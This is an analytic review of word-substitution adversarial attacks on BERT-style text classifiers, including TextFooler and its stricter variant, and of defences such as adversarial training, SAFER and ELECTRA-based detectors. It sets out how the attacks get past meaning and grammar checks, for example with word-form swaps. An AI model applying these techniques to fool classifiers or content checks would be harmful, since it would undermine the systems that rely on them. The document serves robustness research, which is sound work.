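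The attack success rate against BERT fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset. The last three columns show what happened when Morris and colleagues removed one check and kept the other two:

| Texts | TextFooler | TextFooler-Adjusted | Without word check | Without sentence check | Without grammar check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
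| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% | 5.8% |
| Film-review sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% | 11.6% |
| SNLI (inference) | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% | 31.2% | 9.0% |
| MNLI (inference) | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% | 44.4% | 15.4% |

The word check reduces attack success the most. Without it, the attack succeeded on more IMDB reviews than the original TextFooler, even with the sentence threshold still at 0.98. On long reviews, that threshold evidently restricts the attack no more than TextFooler's lenient rules. Removing the grammar checker made hardly any difference.

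### Word forms that pass the checks

A rating of about 4 might suggest that the adjusted attack uses real synonyms. Chiang and Lee sorted its swaps in AG-News items with the same WordNet procedure as before, again for attacks on BERT:

| Type of swap | TextFooler | TextFooler-Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Matched-sense synonym | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| Mismatched-sense synonym | 3.3% | 9.6% |
| Form of the same word | 5.0% | 43.2% |
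| Antonym | 0% | 0% |
| Other | 90.9% | 42.9% |

The "other" share has halved, but mostly because swaps between forms of the same word have taken its place. In a headline about a "Chavez Recall Vote", the attack changed "Vote" to "Voted", and later in the same item it changed "world oil market" to "world oil marketed". Two forms of a word usually have very similar vectors, so these swaps can pass a word threshold that most synonyms fail, and only the grammar checker could have removed them.

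Chiang and Lee tested whether LanguageTool can detect wrong verb forms. They took 1,039 AG-News texts in which it found no errors and changed the verbs by a fixed rule. Third-person verbs such as "plans" lost their ending, past-tense verbs became "-ing" forms, and all other verbs took the third-person form. The rule changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text, but LanguageTool found only 0.97 errors per text. For example, it accepted "IBM to hires even more new workers". A few of the changes are hardly errors, such as "sets a world record" for "set a world record", so these figures may slightly overstate the miss rate.

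Morris and colleagues report that the adjusted attack added no grammatical errors, but they measured this with LanguageTool, which they had already used to screen every swap. Chiang and Lee conclude that the attack exposes a weakness in both LanguageTool and the classifier.

Swaps that preserve the meaning can still cause the classifier to make mistakes. In one film review, the adjusted attack changed "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", and BERT's prediction switched from negative to positive, although nobody would read the new sentence as praise. Since the swap only made a noun plural, the mistake is evidence that BERT is sensitive to small changes in grammar, not that synonyms confuse it.

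### Comparing each version with the original text

Hauser and colleagues found that TextFooler owes much of its success to one detail of its sentence check. After each swap, the attack compares the new text with the version just before that swap, so small changes can add up. The researchers made it compare every version with the original instead and left the thresholds as they were. Success fell from 84.99% to 24.95% on AG-News and from 90.47% to 49.22% on Yelp. They then raised the thresholds in steps:

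| Lowest word similarity | Lowest sentence similarity | Compared with | AG-News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no check | | 88.79% | 91.40% |
| 0.5 | 0.878 | Previous version | 84.99% | 90.47% |
| 0.5 | 0.878 | Original | 24.95% | 49.22% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | Original | 22.52% | 42.59% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | Original | 11.63% | 25.18% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | Original | 7.51% | 11.09% |

Chiang and Lee state that TextFooler already compares each version with the original. The rerun contradicts this, at least for the TextAttack version that Hauser and colleagues used, because their change would have had no effect if the check already worked that way. As published, the sentence check lowered success by only about 4 points on AG-News and 1 point on Yelp, as we would expect if it lets changes accumulate. Chiang and Lee's main test of sentence encoders compared altered texts with the originals, so it was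 stricter than the check TextFooler uses.

Hauser and colleagues also gave the other three attacks TextFooler's word check, a minimum similarity of 0.5 in the counter-fitted vectors:

| Attack | AG-News, original rules | AG-News, with word check | Yelp, original rules | Yelp, with word check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 64.95% | 16.38% | 92.23% | 33.26% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.43% | 20.72% | 93.47% | 49.53% |
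| BAE | 14.27% | 0.32% | 31.50% | 0.41% |

Even this lenient threshold removed most of the successful attacks. Those that remain may still be invalid, since workers accepted only 24% of TextFooler's swaps, though all of them had passed the same word check.

### Robust models or a narrower search

Morris and colleagues conclude that language models are relatively robust to current synonym attacks once the attacks have to keep meaning and grammar. Hauser and colleagues go further and title their paper *BERT is Robust!*. But attack success would probably have fallen even if the stricter rules had removed good and bad swaps alike. An attack succeeds if it finds an altered text that the rules allow and that changes the classifier's answer. Stricter rules allow only some of the texts that were allowed before, so a complete search cannot succeed more often.

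The fall in attack success is evidence of robustness only if the rules removed mostly bad texts and kept most of the good ones. The human ratings support the first condition, but the second has less support. In ten randomly chosen attacks on film-review sentences printed by Morris and colleagues, TextFooler fooled BERT nine times and the adjusted attack fooled it once. The stricter rules were right to block some of TextFooler's swaps, such as changing "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable", which removes the criticism. But TextFooler had also changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", and BERT's answer went from 99.1% negative to 86.6% positive. Most readers would accept that swap, so the stricter rules hid what looks like a real mistake by BERT.

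The low number of queries also suggests a narrow search. The film-review sentences average 20 words, and ranking the words by importance takes up to one query per word. The adjusted attack averaged only 27 queries per sentence, so it could have tried perhaps ten replacements in a typical sentence, and often fewer.

Morris and colleagues also combined the strict rules with the stronger evolutionary search from Genetic, which used about 4,400 queries per sentence, but success rose only from 10.6% to 12.0%. The supply of words that pass the checks therefore limits the attack, and that supply depends on word vectors that often rank "films" above a good synonym of "film". Genetic's search also did better under TextFooler's original rules, so TextFooler's higher published success rate came from laxer rules, not a better search.

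Multiplying TextFooler's success rate by the share of its successes that are valid doesn't show how often a valid attack is possible either. Hauser and colleagues estimate that about 4% of its successes are valid, which on AG-News is about 3% of all attempts. But TextFooler stops at the first text that changes the classifier's answer. If that text is invalid, an untried valid one might still exist.

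Chiang and Lee are more cautious than the other two teams. They leave open whether real synonym attacks are very rare or whether better methods would find more. This is the safer reading, because current attacks find few valid errors but don't show how many exist. Even the strict attack fooled BERT on about one IMDB review in seven, which is a noticeable weakness if most of those reviews kept their meaning.

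### Filters for antonyms and word senses

Thresholds restrict every kind of swap, while a dictionary makes it possible to restrict just the two kinds known to be bad, antonyms and wrong-sense synonyms.

BERT-Attack filters out antonyms in sentiment tasks but not in others. Li and colleagues do not compare its success with the filter on and off, but their human evaluation covers one task of each kind. For IMDB reviews, where the filter was on, annotators' accuracy fell from 91% on the original texts to 85% on the attacked ones. For MNLI, where it was off, accuracy fell from 90% to 70%.

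Antonyms could partly explain the larger drop, but Li and colleagues offer another explanation. The two sentences in an MNLI pair often share words, so changing a shared word can break the link between them. In one published example, the attack changed "Some rooms have balconies" to "Many rooms have balconies", where the other sentence claimed that all of the rooms do. "Many" is not an antonym of "some", so a dictionary filter would not have blocked the swap.

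An antonym filter would have very little effect on PWWS or TextFooler, because they rarely swap in a word that WordNet lists as an antonym of the original. It is more useful for attacks that take their substitutes from BERT.

A sense filter should have a much larger effect on PWWS. Chiang and Lee's first recommendation for future attacks is to consider word senses when replacing words with WordNet synonyms. SemAttack's candidates depend partly on context, and it did well with readers. But it also uses typos, so its results don't isolate the benefit of choosing the right sense.

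Running PWWS on the same texts with and without a sense filter would measure that benefit directly, provided the filter chose senses much more accurately than NLTK's version of Lesk.

### Training on attacked texts

Researchers also train classifiers on attacked texts, hoping to make the classifiers more robust. In this adversarial training, each attacked text keeps the original's label, which is wrong if the attack has changed the correct class. For example, the review that TextFooler turned into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike" would enter the training data as a positive review.

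From 9,595 film-review sentences, TextFooler produced 7,382 attacked texts and the stricter TextFooler-Adjusted produced 825. Morris and colleagues added each set to the original training data and trained BERT five times on each version. TextFooler's texts slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, while the stricter set slightly raised it. We would expect this if many of TextFooler's texts had wrong labels, but its set was also about nine times as large, so the difference could be due to the quality of the texts or their number.

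Neither set made BERT significantly harder to attack. Jin and colleagues had reported that training on TextFooler's texts improved robustness. Morris and colleagues suggest that Jin's team may have trained only one model per dataset and seen a chance improvement, since results varied a lot between training runs.

Li and colleagues found that training an MNLI classifier on attacked texts raised its accuracy under BERT-Attack from 7.9% to 23.1%. Its accuracy on ordinary texts fell only from 85.1% to 84.6%.

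Hauser and colleagues worked with far more examples, over 100,000 attacked texts for AG-News and nearly 180,000 for Yelp. They also tested a cheaper method that does not run an attack at all. During training, it replaces up to 40% of a text's words, starting with the most important, with random words that have a similarity of at least 0.5. The table shows how often TextFooler then succeeded:

| Training | AG-News | Yelp |
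|---|---|---|
| Ordinary texts only | 84.99% | 90.47% |
| TextFooler's texts added beforehand | 56.20% | 95.12% |
| Attacked texts generated during training | 34.54% | 59.52% |
| Random similar words | 52.37% | 29.79% |

Training on TextFooler's own texts helped on AG-News but not on Yelp. Hauser and colleagues suspect that the Yelp texts were less useful for training because the attack had needed to change fewer words in them.

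The researchers reduced the attack's success rate further, to about 4% on both datasets, by adding a step after training. For each text, a program makes eight versions by replacing words with random similar ones, then adds up the classifier's outputs. They did not let the attack search against the complete system, so an attacker who could query it might do better.

These results show that a classifier can learn to ignore the words TextFooler inserts. This helps only when the swaps leave the correct class unchanged. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that a text with 40% of its words replaced may no longer be a valid input, and say they need so many changes only because the attacks make so many. A classifier that keeps the same prediction after that many replacements might also keep it when they reverse the text's meaning.

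### Models that stop noticing antonyms

Chen, Ji and Evans tested for this side effect. They trained models with SAFER, a 2020 method that randomly replaces words with supposed synonyms at every training step to make the classifier's answers more stable. They then ran two attacks on the trained models. The synonym attack succeeds if the classifier changes its answer. The antonym attack replaces one word with a WordNet antonym and succeeds if the classifier keeps its answer, which is usually an obstinate error.

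The table gives attack success rates against BERT on natural language inference (MNLI) and Quora duplicate-question detection. A2T is a more conventional form of adversarial training, and Balanced Adversarial Training is the remedy Chen, Ji and Evans propose.

| Training | MNLI, synonym attack | MNLI, antonym attack | Quora, synonym attack | Quora, antonym attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% | 21.2% | 44.9% |
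| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% | 14.7% | 36.3% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 4.8% | 50.1% |
| Balanced Adversarial Training | 25.7% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 16.2% |

SAFER made the models much more stable under synonym swaps but also more likely to miss an antonym. The increase in missed antonyms was larger for RoBERTa on MNLI, where the antonym attack's success rate rose from 55.9% to 67.2%.

Chen, Ji and Evans's results for A2T do not support their claim that this is a risk of adversarial training in general. A2T left the antonym attack's success rate almost unchanged on MNLI and lowered it on Quora. For RoBERTa, it raised the rate by only one or two points. A2T also protected less against synonym swaps than SAFER did, so the side effect may appear only when training strongly enforces stability.

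The quality of the training synonyms may also matter. Chen, Ji and Evans say they took them from GloVe vectors and don't mention counter-fitting. If they used ordinary GloVe vectors, which place some opposites close together, SAFER may have directly taught the models to treat some antonyms as synonyms. Some of the attack's swaps were poor. One replaced "continued" with "incessant", producing "Employers have incessant to operate motor vehicles".

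Balanced Adversarial Training shows the model both kinds of change. For each training text x, a program makes a version x_s with synonyms and a version x_a with an antonym. In the version of the method used for the table, training adds this penalty to the usual one for wrong answers:

max(0, d(x, x_s) + m − d(x, x_a)).

Here d is the distance between the model's vectors for two texts, on a scale from 0 to 1, and m is a margin. Chen, Ji and Evans got the best results with m close to 1. With m = 1, the penalty is zero only if the synonym version's vector points in the same direction as the original's and the antonym version is at the maximum distance from the original.

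This cut the antonym attack's success on MNLI from 57.5% to 34.3% without lowering accuracy on ordinary texts. But it protected less well against synonym swaps, which succeeded 25.7% of the time, compared with 10.6% after SAFER.

The training and the test both use WordNet's antonyms, so the gain may not extend to opposites that WordNet doesn't list, such as "enthusiastic" for "amateurish". People also did not check that each antonym changed the correct label, so some unchanged predictions may have been right. In a further test, Chen, Ji and Evans added or removed "not" instead of using antonyms. SAFER made models more likely to miss the change on Quora questions but had no significant effect of this kind on MNLI.

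### The same attacks in 2026

Researchers still test defences on the output of these attacks. In *RTD-Guard*, Zhu and colleagues introduce a detector that uses ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot words that a program has replaced. The detector masks the five most suspicious words in a text and flags the text as an attack if the classifier's confidence changes by a large amount.

Zhu and colleagues describe TextFooler's replacements as "carefully selected synonyms" and define attacked texts as semantically similar to the originals. Their AG-News and IMDB test texts come from the same public collection that Chiang and Lee analysed. They report three measures of how well the detector separates attacked texts from ordinary ones, but none of whether the attacked texts keep their meaning.

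On AG-News, the detector's area under the ROC curve was 0.984 for TextFooler, 0.983 for PWWS and 0.978 for BAE. These scores are high, but the detector looks for words that do not fit their context, and the collection contains many such words. In one printed example, "fraud squad chief" has become "hoax battalion leiter". A well-chosen synonym would be much harder to detect this way.

The score for TextFooler-Adjusted was almost as high, at 0.975. But more than two in five of the attack's swaps in AG-News replace a word with another form of the same word rather than a synonym, which makes the score weaker evidence. Many of these swaps are ungrammatical, as in "world oil marketed", so a model trained to spot replaced words should find them easily.

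The scores show that the detector can recognise the texts these attacks produce, which is useful to anyone who expects such attacks. They are much weaker evidence that it would catch an attack that uses real synonyms. The detector also gets credit for flagging a text whose meaning has reversed, even if the classifier's new answer is correct.

*ZeroGAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models that classify items in a network, such as papers linked by citations, partly from each item's text. In its main text attack, a language model, Qwen3.6-27B, rewrites up to 40% of the test items to move them away from their predicted class. The paper puts TextFooler in an appendix because texts that fool one model often fail to fool another.

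This attack lowered accuracy by about a fifth of its original level for the two kinds of model that predict with a large language model. But the instructions that Zhang and colleagues describe require similar length and fluency, not the same meaning. A rewritten summary could therefore describe a paper on a different subject. A model that assigned it to a different class would then be right, but the benchmark would count an error.
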